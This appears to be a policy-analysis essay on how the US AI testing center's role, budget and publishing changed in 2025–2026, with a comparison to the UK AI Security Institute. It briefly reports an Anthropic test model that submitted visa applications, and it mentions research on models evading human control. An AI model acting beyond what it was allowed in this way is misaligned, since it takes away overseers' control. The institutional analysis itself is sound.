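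The Accord is voluntary and relies on private auditors, not the government, to check companies' controls. Companies that hire these auditors may see less need for a government evaluation, although the auditors check whether monitoring works and don't test what a model can do, as an evaluator would. The promise to set standards overlaps more directly with the center's work. NIST's guidelines are also voluntary, and they gain influence when courts, customers and insurers treat them as a measure of reasonable care. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argued that the Accord could shape expectations of reasonable conduct in much the same way, even for companies that did not sign. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that on 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines for the Accord's four main goals, with auditors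 to be hired by the end of the month.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The group reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

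The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Clayton and Cairncross took charge of implementing the Accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that Michael received a committee on incident reporting, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

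Michael's committee may matter most for the center. It will design a system for developers to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other failures. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter reportedly also raises the question of whether to make these warnings legally required. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, and that week the Force's leaders warned companies against reporting incidents late. On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, the center helped publish its voluntary practices for such incidents. The center was therefore advising companies on how to handle incidents while the Force was preparing to receive the reports. Evaluators learn what to test for from real failures, so the center will lose a valuable source of information if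 the reports don't reach it.

The last addition is the informal reporting line to the White House. When the Associated Press asked about the center for its November story, which ABC News also ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the White House didn't answer specific questions and pointed to the new Force instead. If the story's anonymous sources are right, the center's staff now report informally to the White House as well as formally, through NIST, to the Commerce Secretary.

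### Who held each function before and after

The "before" column is based on the center's published tasks and agreements. These never gave it a monopoly on testing, since other agencies' evaluators could join its tests. The "after" column includes arrangements that the government has announced but may not yet have put into practice.

| Function | Before June 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
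| Testing advanced models for cyber capabilities | US center, with other agencies | US center; also a classified process under the Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Deciding which models count as covered | No such category | NSA director |
| Early access to unreleased models | US center, by agreement with individual developers | US center; also a voluntary window of up to 30 days for the government |
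| Choosing partners for early access | Developers | Developers and the government together, under the framework |
| Testing for biological and chemical risks | US center, with other agencies | No change in the order |
| Voluntary standards | US center and the rest of NIST, with industry | The same; also meetings of the Accord's signatories |
| Outside checks on developers' safety controls | No general arrangement | Auditors hired by the Accord's signatories |
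| Receiving incident reports | Not on the center's task list | Michael's committee is designing a system |
| Supervising the center | Commerce Secretary, through NIST | The same; reportedly also a White House office |

The center keeps all its functions, but it now shares several of them with more powerful offices, and all the new decision-making powers went to other bodies.

### Could the additions strengthen the center?

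A new body placed on top of an old one can help the old one. The new offices need people who can test AI models, and the center has completed more than 40 evaluations. The Force's four leaders run an intelligence office, a consumer regulator, a defence research programme and a personnel agency. Kupor said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. If the Force wants to verify companies' claims independently, the center is an obvious candidate to do it.

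The center might also gain influence over what happens after a test. CNA reported that Clayton told CNBC the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with AI wrongdoing. The FTC's chairman sits on the Force, so a serious finding that reached him might have consequences that the center could not impose alone.

The center could also get more money. By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support, according to ABC News, and officials who work close to the president may find it easier to make the same case.

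Most of the expected gains have not yet happened. Five months after the order, the center still had $10 million a year and no permanent head. This is only weak evidence against the optimists, because federal budgets take a long time to change. The losses are easier to document. Trump put the NSA director's role in writing and gave the Force its own responsibility for the Accord.

An informal reporting line is a poor way to strengthen a public body. It does not create a budget or a right to see information, and the White House can end it without telling anyone. It can also let an official ask for a softer conclusion without leaving much of a record. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Doubling the center's budget would not resolve her concern, since more money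 does not make its staff freer to report an unwelcome result.

The order and the later additions have probably reduced the center's influence over decisions on cyber risk. Their effect on its capacity is still unclear, but the Force's report, due by mid-February, should provide some evidence. A recommendation that the center verify companies' safety claims, with money and staff attached, would support the optimists' view. If the Force gave this work to the NSA or left it entirely to private auditors, the case for decline would be stronger.

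If developers keep bringing unreleased models to the center after joining the classified framework, the new layer is adding to the old one, but if they let their agreements with the center lapse, it is drawing access away. Another test is whether the NSA's director relies on the center's results when designating models. The best evidence on independence would be a record of whose judgement prevailed when the center's evaluators and the White House disagreed.

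## Drift: an unchanged mandate in a changing field

While the White House was adding new offices around the US center, the center's own budget did not change. The center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, developers built AI agents capable of breaking into other companies' networks. These agents are probably harder and more expensive to test than a chatbot, so the same budget may now pay for much less of the work.

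### How a policy changes when nobody changes it

The idea of drift comes from research on the American welfare state. Legislators had repealed few social programmes during two decades of conservative opposition, so around 2000 most scholars thought the programmes had survived. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, agreed that most of the rules remained in place but argued that the programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, as jobs became less secure, more marriages ended and employers offered less health insurance. He used "drift" for changes in the "operation or effect" of a policy that happen without significant changes in its structure.

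One of his examples is a 1974 law on workplace benefits, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. A minor clause that almost nobody noticed exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. At the time, most firms bought cover from insurers, who spread medical costs across many workplaces. Firms then rushed to set up their own plans, partly to escape the states' rules. When states later tried to help the growing number of uninsured people, the clause hindered them. To keep the states out, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the law, which was fairly easy for a strong lobby on a complicated subject.

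Scholars disagree about how deliberate drift has to be. Hacker allowed for drift that nobody intended, though he thought much of it came from people who blocked an update on purpose. In *Drift and conversion*, Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) wrote more strictly of institutions "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts. Their example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) returned to the wider view, arguing that drift can happen without anyone blocking an update, since legislators may lack the votes for one or care more about something else.

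On the wider view, drift includes ordinary neglect, such as a fee that stays at its 1990 level because everyone has forgotten about it. Drift becomes political when someone knows about the gap and could close it, but doesn't. It counts as political whether a legislator wants the programme to wither or is busy with a tax bill. Showing that the motive was hostile requires further evidence, such as a record of someone opposing the update.

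### A different meaning of "drift"

Scholars of American government use the term "bureaucratic drift" for nearly the opposite of policy drift. *A Race for the Regs* explains that bureaucratic drift occurs when legislators give an agency authority and its officials use it to make policies the legislators didn't want. Policy drift can occur even when officials follow the law faithfully, because the world changes while the law stays the same.

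If staff at the imaginary food laboratory start testing for the seventh bacterium without permission, they correct the policy drift, but legislators who wanted a short list could accuse them of bureaucratic drift. The remedies conflict because tighter instructions keep officials obedient but also make it harder for them to adapt. A related argument, from the abstract of a talk listed on Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy*, is that delegating decisions to autonomous agencies can protect policies from outside change.

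Bureaucratic drift hardly applies to the US center. Congress funds it but has never written its tasks into law, so the staff have no statutory mandate to depart from. They answer to the Commerce Secretary, who can rewrite their task list.

### The center's money

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, of which $10 million was its appropriation. The rest was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. This explains why Transformer estimated the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's, while the Associated Press, counting only the appropriation, made it about eight times. A two-year loan is a poor basis for hiring people whom the center will need for longer.

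Several people with influence over the budget wanted it to grow. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He was answering Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish the center in law. The House science committee had advanced the bill on 25 June with a figure of $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported that amount.

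Accounts differ on why the larger sum failed. According to FedScoop, Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because he couldn't yet say exactly what the center would need. Transformer cited two people familiar with the discussions who said that House appropriators had set a $20 million ceiling and that a procedural rule prevented members from exceeding it. Both explanations may be true. Even the $20 million would only be authorised, and Congress would still have to appropriate it separately.

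ABC News reported that OpenAI, whose models the center tests, requested more funding for the center. OpenAI was thus asking the government to close the gap, whereas the firms in Hacker's example benefited from the gap and defended it. However, a company gives up little by making a public request, and a respected government evaluation can help to sell a model.

Kratsios also told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. A center with a flat budget has done fairly well compared with agencies that face cuts. But the $5 billion pledge is 500 times the center's annual appropriation, so a general shortage of money for AI can't fully explain the flat budget.

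### Staff and directors

The center had around a dozen staff in 2024. In July 2026, Transformer gave no count, reporting only that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the center. The reports of departures don't specify how many people left or from which teams. Those who remained in July included Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. Transformer wrote that many people thought the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Kratsios told the House hearing that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. A budget that is flat in dollars therefore pays for fewer of them as companies raise their pay.

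The center lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April, and the White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns that month and resigned on 20 July.

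Arvind Raman has been acting director since then. He had become head of NIST only three weeks earlier, and he still holds both jobs. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. The department expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks". The center still had no permanent head when the Associated Press published its November story almost sixteen weeks later.

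Meanwhile, the government seemed to be asking more of the center. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that by the time Fall left, the White House had made the center's work a key means of judging which models had dangerous new abilities. Transformer, however, argued that the center's tests had little influence on the administration's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, though neither account suggests that the staff had less to test.

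### What a flat budget buys

A fixed budget can fall behind quickly. Suppose the cost of running benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on the newest models triples every year, which is the low end of an estimate Gundlach and colleagues published in November 2025. If the center spends the same amount each year, it can afford a third as many runs after one year and a ninth as many after two. In general, if the budget grows by a factor *b* each year and the cost of a run by a factor *g*, the number of runs after *t* years is the original number multiplied by (*b*/*g*)^*t*.

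In the table, the center starts with 100 runs on a $10 million budget and, for simplicity, spends all its money on runs. In the rows with a larger budget, the increase comes in the first year and lasts.

| Cost of a run | Annual budget | Runs after one year | Runs after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $10 million | 100 | 100 |
| Doubles every year | $10 million | 50 | 25 |
| Triples every year | $10 million | 33 | 11 |
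| Triples every year | $15 million | 50 | 17 |
| Triples every year | $20 million | 67 | 22 |
| Triples every year | $100 million | 333 | 111 |

On these assumptions, doubling the budget to $20 million would still leave the center with less than a quarter of its original runs after two years. Obernolte's $100 million would pay for slightly more runs than it had originally, but a year later the number would fall to 37.

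In practice, the center also pays salaries, so it could protect testing for a time by cutting other work. If it spent $1 million on tests in the first year, the same number of tests would cost $3 million in the second and $9 million in the third, leaving $1 million for everything else. An outsider who counted only tests would see no decline until the money had nearly run out.

Fewer runs also make each result less certain. If a model succeeds in half of 900 attempts at hacking tasks, an evaluator can estimate its success rate to within about 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. With 100 attempts the margin is about 10 points, which could hide a real improvement between two versions of the model.

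Other assumptions make the squeeze much milder. Developers may let the center use their models for free, which would make staff time matter more than the price of a run. Evaluators can also choose fewer and better tests, or automate some of their work. The cost of a given level of ability usually falls as cheaper models catch up, so last year's dangers may become easier to test for. The problem is worst for the newest models, which NIST founded the center to examine.

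Public evidence of the center's output is limited. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US center. A shortage of resources could explain this, but the center may also have reported its findings privately or concentrated on other risks.

### Applying the test to the budget

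People clearly knew about the gap, since Brad Carson called for adequate resources in June 2025, a few months before fiscal year 2026 began. There is less evidence that the officials in charge agreed with him then. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 Kratsios wanted the center to focus on standards, "what NIST is really good at". He may not have thought then that testing needed much more money, but by July he did.

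Officials also had the power to act. Congress can appropriate more money, the administration can request it, and the loan shows that officials could find some without a new law. Their response was limited and slow. Because Kratsios made his concession near the end of fiscal year 2026, the 2027 budget is a better test of whether officials will knowingly leave the gap open. That fiscal year began on 1 October, and the allocation reported in November was unchanged.

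The budget therefore looks like political drift, though probably the mild kind that Galvin and Hacker describe, in which an update loses out to other priorities. No one appears to have argued publicly for keeping the center at $10 million. The reported spending ceiling came closest to blocking an increase, and it could have prevented one even if every member of the science committee had wanted it.

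The mandate is a weaker case of drift than the budget, because any drift in the current version can only have begun in 2025 and its six tasks are broad enough to cover new dangers. Hacker's theory helps explain the difference. He expected drift where a policy is hard to change formally and hard to turn to new purposes from within. A Commerce Secretary can redefine the center's goals, but he can't raise its budget from $10 million to $20 million by reinterpreting it.

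### Is the field too fast, and the politics too deliberate?

One could object that drift is the wrong concept for a body only three years old. Galvin and Hacker describe drift as gradual and relatively hidden, and they chose cases they could follow over a long period. But the center's shortage of money came up in open hearings within a few years of its founding.

But drift depends on how fast the world changes relative to the rules, not on how many years pass. At 3 per cent inflation, prices take about 74 years to rise ninefold, whereas the cost of testing in the example above does so in two. A fast-moving field therefore makes drift more likely, unless someone updates the rules equally fast. The objection is stronger when it concerns how visible drift is. In Hacker's example, employers benefited because few voters understood the 1974 clause, but anyone who follows AI policy can find out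 that the center is short of money.

The objection that the politics is too deliberate is stronger, because much of what happened to the center resulted from things the administration did. The White House removed Burns, and in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. These actions changed how the center worked, so they aren't drift. Deliberate inaction is different, and Hacker and colleagues make it part of their definition of drift. It also has a political advantage because, as *Litigating policy drift* points out, policymakers can plausibly deny that they intended the result.

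The vacancy at the top is hard to classify. The Commerce Department's account suggests an ordinary delay, since Fall was temporary, Raman was looking at candidates, and the right people are expensive. Burns's removal after four days may also have discouraged good applicants. But the administration replaced Burns within weeks at most, so it can fill the post quickly when it wants to, and it had shown that it cared who held the job. An acting director who also has a much larger agency to run may suit officials who would like the center's staff to report informally to the White House.

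Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) warn in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that claims of drift need strong evidence because inaction is difficult to see. The department's hiring records would be the most useful evidence about the vacancy. If the department made offers and candidates turned them down over pay, the post is empty because of the budget, and the vacancy is a consequence of drift. If NIST put forward a qualified candidate and the White House refused, the vacancy is a choice and a means of control. Records showing that the search stopped soon after July, with no candidate rejected and no reason given, would come closest to showing that the vacancy is itself drift.

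## Displacement, and how to tell it from the other three

Displacement replaces the existing rules with new ones, unlike drift, which leaves them unchanged. It tends to be the easiest of the four mechanisms to recognise, because there is usually a signed, dated text that anyone can look up.

Mahoney and Thelen describe both sudden and slow displacement. It can happen suddenly in a revolution, when the old institutions collapse and the winners create new ones. In slow displacement, reformers start a competing institution, and people defect to it until the old rules hardly matter. If every British worker had left SERPS, a public pension scheme, for a private pension, the private system would have displaced the public one without a vote to abolish it.

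### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he did so within hours of taking office, ending a framework that had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the official policy, called for an action plan, and required a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order.

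The US center outlived the order because the Commerce Department had created it inside NIST, an agency with its own statute and budget. When Trump revoked the order, the center lost much of its political backing but kept its legal basis and, until June, its old name.

For federal AI policy as a whole, this was sudden displacement, since Trump replaced one policy with another within three days. "Repeal" better describes what happened in January 2025 to the companies' duty to share safety data, because nothing immediately replaced it. Trump did not ask developers for early access to their models until June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, and he made it voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in that order resemble those in Biden's.

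### The instruction to stop publishing

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed people, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was to last while officials implemented Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed the week before. The center kept testing models and working with other agencies.

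The Journal's sources also said White House officials had told the center to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer wrote that the Commerce Department had removed it without explanation. Both accounts can be right if the department acted on the White House's instruction.

The order doesn't name the center, so the halt did not follow from its text alone. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others resented his influence because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and spoke of a "whole-of-government effort", but the Journal quoted no confirmation or denial from her. The White House and the center did not immediately respond to Gizmodo, whose article *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit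 at the Worst Possible Time* described the halt as a pause. The instruction to halt does not appear to be public.

### What stopped, and when Congress objected

The Associated Press's November report was too broad in claiming that the center had stopped publishing its research. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, NIST released an assessment of a Chinese model, summarised in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Six days later it published a joint study with the UK institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered another Chinese model. NIST's list of the center's news also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

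Other research continued too. In October the data company Scale AI published a 600-question chemistry benchmark it had developed with the center, along with findings from about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The center's October guidelines on incidents even encouraged companies to share details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In November NIST published the center's draft on measuring uplift.

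The July assessments were both of Chinese models, but the full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also includes American results for comparison. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, against 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both American models had some of their safeguards switched off. Officials had therefore allowed the center to publish sensitive findings about American models, though not in a report devoted to one. They may have exempted assessments of Chinese models from the halt at the start, or begun to clear reports one at a time.

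Some findings did disappear from the reports on Chinese models. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said the center had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 report has chapters on capabilities, cyberattacks, agent security and safeguards, but none on censorship. The White House had told the center in its 2025 AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", so officials could leave them out without breaking a rule.

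The June halt interrupted a practice of publishing some evaluation results, not all of them. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says the center had already published more than 40 evaluations, but this is probably a misreading of NIST's May announcement, which gave that figure for *completed* evaluations. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

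Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the halt within three weeks of the Journal's report. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His office announced the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The Associated Press dated the first questions from Congress to August, probably because of Khanna's letter. Strictly speaking, Budd made a request, whereas Khanna asked officials to justify the halt and set a deadline for their answer.

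Budd supported the NSA's work on AI security and wanted the agency to work with the center. He defended publication mainly as a way to help American companies compete and avoid unsafe Chinese models. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after his letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced the decision.

### Which mechanism fits the instruction?

The instruction would count as sudden displacement only if officials had replaced a rule that required publication. The center's earlier agreements contained no such rule, and the Action Plan left publication to officials' judgement. Slow displacement is more plausible, because the classified testing process could gradually take over the job of informing people about what a model can do. Budd understood the order to let the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers.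 If slow displacement were happening, officials and companies would come to rely on the classified results while the public ones disappeared. The July reports count against this so far.

Layering fits best on the current evidence. Officials had just added the classified process, and they reportedly tied the halt to it while leaving the center's tasks in place. Hindustan Times reported that the section on AI threats in the national security memorandum that followed the order mentioned security officials but not the center. The case for layering would be stronger with the text of the instruction or a record of security agencies clearing the center's drafts. Without either, "rule" may be too formal a word for the instruction, which could have been given by phone.

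Whether this is conversion depends on who uses the test results. Published results help companies choose software and researchers check each other's work. If only security officials see the results, the same test mainly helps the government decide which models to restrict. A permanent switch from publishing results to showing them only to security officials would be conversion, even if the staff ran the same tests. The evidence would be who requests the tests, who receives the findings, and whether publication fully resumes once the order is in force.

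It's hard to say when that will be. The White House had reportedly finished its testing framework by early August, but five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August that "many questions of implementation remain", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The longer the halt outlasts its stated reason, the stronger the case for conversion. The missing censorship findings don't fit a simple account of conversion to promoting American AI, because those findings would have embarrassed a competitor.

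Drift is the weakest candidate because, if the Journal is right, officials acted deliberately. Defending it would require showing that officials gave no instruction and that the reports dwindled for other reasons, such as staff running out of time or finding that results on more capable models had become too dangerous to publish.

### A short decision procedure

Before choosing a label, it's necessary to specify the institution and the period. Otherwise two people can disagree about Executive Order 14110 when one has federal policy in mind and the other means the center. After that, four questions do most of the work:

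1. Did someone remove a formal rule? If another rule took its place, the change is displacement. If nothing did, it is a repeal.
2. Did someone add a rule or body while the old one stayed? If the addition changes what the old one does, the change is layering.
3. Did the goal change while the rules stayed the same? If so, the change is conversion.
4. Did only the surroundings change? If the institution's effect changed as a result, the change is drift.

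It's best to answer all four questions instead of stopping at the first "yes". The table lists all four answers for some events of 2025 and 2026.

| Event | Rule removed? | Rule or body added? | Goal changed? | Only surroundings changed? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 (federal AI policy) | Yes | Yes, three days later | Yes | No | Displacement |
| New name and tasks for the center, June 2025 | Only if the task list counts as a rule | Only if the task list counts as a rule | Partly | No | Partial conversion |
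| Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes | Not for the center | No | Layering |
| Halt to publication, June 2026 | None known | Apparently | Unclear | No | Layering, provisionally |
| Flat budget, 2024 to 2026 | No | No | No | Yes | Drift |
| "Super intelligence" name, autumn 2026 | No | No | No | No | None |

The first two questions are about documents, so outsiders can often answer them. The third takes more judgement, because officials can change a goal without writing it down.

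### Do the categories overlap?

A sceptic could object that the table makes the categories look neater than they are. Slow displacement and layering both begin with a new institution beside an old one, and only later events separate them. Anyone who waits for the outcome can choose whichever label fits, so no event will count against the scheme. The reasoning could also become circular, because Mahoney and Thelen link each mechanism to political conditions, and a scholar who already knows the conditions may unconsciously choose the label that the theory predicts.

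The categories overlap. Thelen's history of German apprenticeship, for instance, includes both conversion and layering. The overlap does little harm if the scholar states which change each label refers to.

The objection about hindsight is more serious. The best response is to choose a label early and state what would prove it wrong. If the halt to publication is layering, we should expect the center to keep publishing some assessments, with delays or gaps caused by the new security process. If by the end of 2027 the center tests as many models as before but publishes nothing about any of them, conversion is the better label. If it has stopped testing advanced models because the NSA does so instead, that would point to slow displacement.

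To reduce the risk of circular reasoning, someone who hasn't studied the political conditions could assign the labels. Neither precaution works as well for past cases, where everybody knows the outcome. Labels assigned in hindsight can still describe those cases accurately, but they are weak evidence for a theory about causes.

Several labels can apply to one case when they refer to different institutions, parts of an institution or periods. Trump displaced Biden's AI policy in January 2025, and the Commerce Secretary partially converted the center that June. Layering and drift can also happen at the same time, as when new offices took over decisions on cyber risk while the center's budget stayed flat. But someone who gives two labels to the same change, in the same part of an institution over the same period, usually hasn't decided what the institution is.

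Sometimes a label adds nothing. We would need evidence about what Burns's successor did differently to call Burns's removal a step towards conversion, for example. A budget cut would technically count as displacement, because Congress replaces one appropriation with another, but "cut" is clearer.

The labels are most useful when they show how opponents could reverse a change. After displacement, opponents have to restore the old rule or win a new one. After layering, they can remove the addition or settle which body has the final say. A converted body needs different leaders or a more specific mandate, and one that has drifted needs an update. Classifying the June instruction as layering reminds readers that the center's tasks are still in place, so officials could lift whatever remains of the halt without a new law or executive order.

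## The UK institute and other national bodies compared

The US center lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025, and a year later officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The UK institute lost the same word four months before the US center did but has since gained money and staff, so the US name change was not necessarily an early sign of the order to stop publishing.

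### What the British renaming dropped and kept

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would continue to study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A new team, working with the Home Office, would study criminal uses such as committing fraud and making images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

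Officials gave inconsistent accounts of how much they were changing. They wrote of a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute, but Kyle said in the same press release that its work "won't change". Ten days later he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. The full statement is in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

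Kyle's "always" is mostly fair, because the institute had concentrated on dangerous capabilities from the start, although the Bletchley Declaration also mentioned disinformation, as Araujo and colleagues noted. Early critics complained that the first institutes neglected bias, so the UK institute probably had little work on it to drop. But a critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* said the government had previously committed to tackling a wider range of harms to people and society through the institute. If so, the government mainly abandoned a commitment rather than existing work.

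How the government treats loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human oversight, is a better test of whether "security" replaced "safety". A government interested only in criminals and hostile states could ignore that danger. The February press release didn't mention it, but Kyle did in his statement to MPs, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute was still working on it in March 2026, when a minister said that it was studying both the abilities a model would need to evade human control and the tendency of models to act against their developers' intentions. It was also supporting outside research through the Alignment Project, a consortium distributing up to £27 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

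Outsiders interpreted the renaming differently. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) saw a turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. According to the press release, however, the defence partnership was meant to assess the risks of advanced AI, though a defence partner may well influence which risks seem urgent. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) said the new name reflected a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The institute's stated focus did expand on crime, but it narrowed on social harms.

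### An institute that a prime minister can move

The UK institute has no statute of its own. In 2025 it was a directorate, an ordinary division of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Members of both Houses of Parliament asked that year whether it would get legal powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a minister telling the Commons in July that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In October a minister in the Lords answered a question about binding regulatory functions by describing the institute's research.

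A year later, in July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT, the institute's department, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes this as the prime minister's decision. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to lead the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. He said such a reorganisation takes 12 months, about three generations of advanced models.

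The UK institute and the US center have both moved closer to the head of government. The British government announced the move and named the new department, whereas the US center's reported line to the White House is informal and unconfirmed. Some of the new British links are also public. In September the government appointed Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 30 November the institute and the prime minister's office both published a letter to the prime minister from the institute's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

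Openness doesn't guarantee independence. Leung, who holds two posts, could bring the institute's warnings to the people who set AI strategy, or bring the taskforce's interest in growth back to the institute.

### Money and staff

In April 2025, two months after the renaming, DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year ending in March 2026 (DSIT, 2025). In October it published plans to set aside £60 million for each of the following four years to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025), a planned cut of 9 per cent followed by a freeze. The five years still total £306 million, about three times the £100 million until 2030 that Araujo and colleagues recorded in 2024.

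The cost of testing new models rises quickly, so the freeze would have exposed the UK institute to the same kind of drift as the US center, though from a much higher starting point. The institute publicly described part of this problem in a July 2026 research briefing, which MLex summarised in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute argued that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

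In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The effect on the institute's annual budget depends on how many years the money has to last. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. The briefing may have helped, but ministers had other reasons to act, including a series of security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

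An Associated Press story carried by ABC News compared the US center's $10 million with a British budget eight times as large. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120 million into $161 million. At that rate, the planned £60 million is about $80 million, so the comparison probably leaves out the increase. With £100 million a year, the UK institute would have about 13 times as much as the US center.

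The staff has grown too. Araujo and colleagues counted "dozens of researchers" in 2024, and DSIT (2026) reported over 100 technical staff in July 2026. DSIT has an incentive to praise its own institute in an annual report, but a headcount is harder to inflate than the report's claim of world leadership.

### Testing and publication since the renaming

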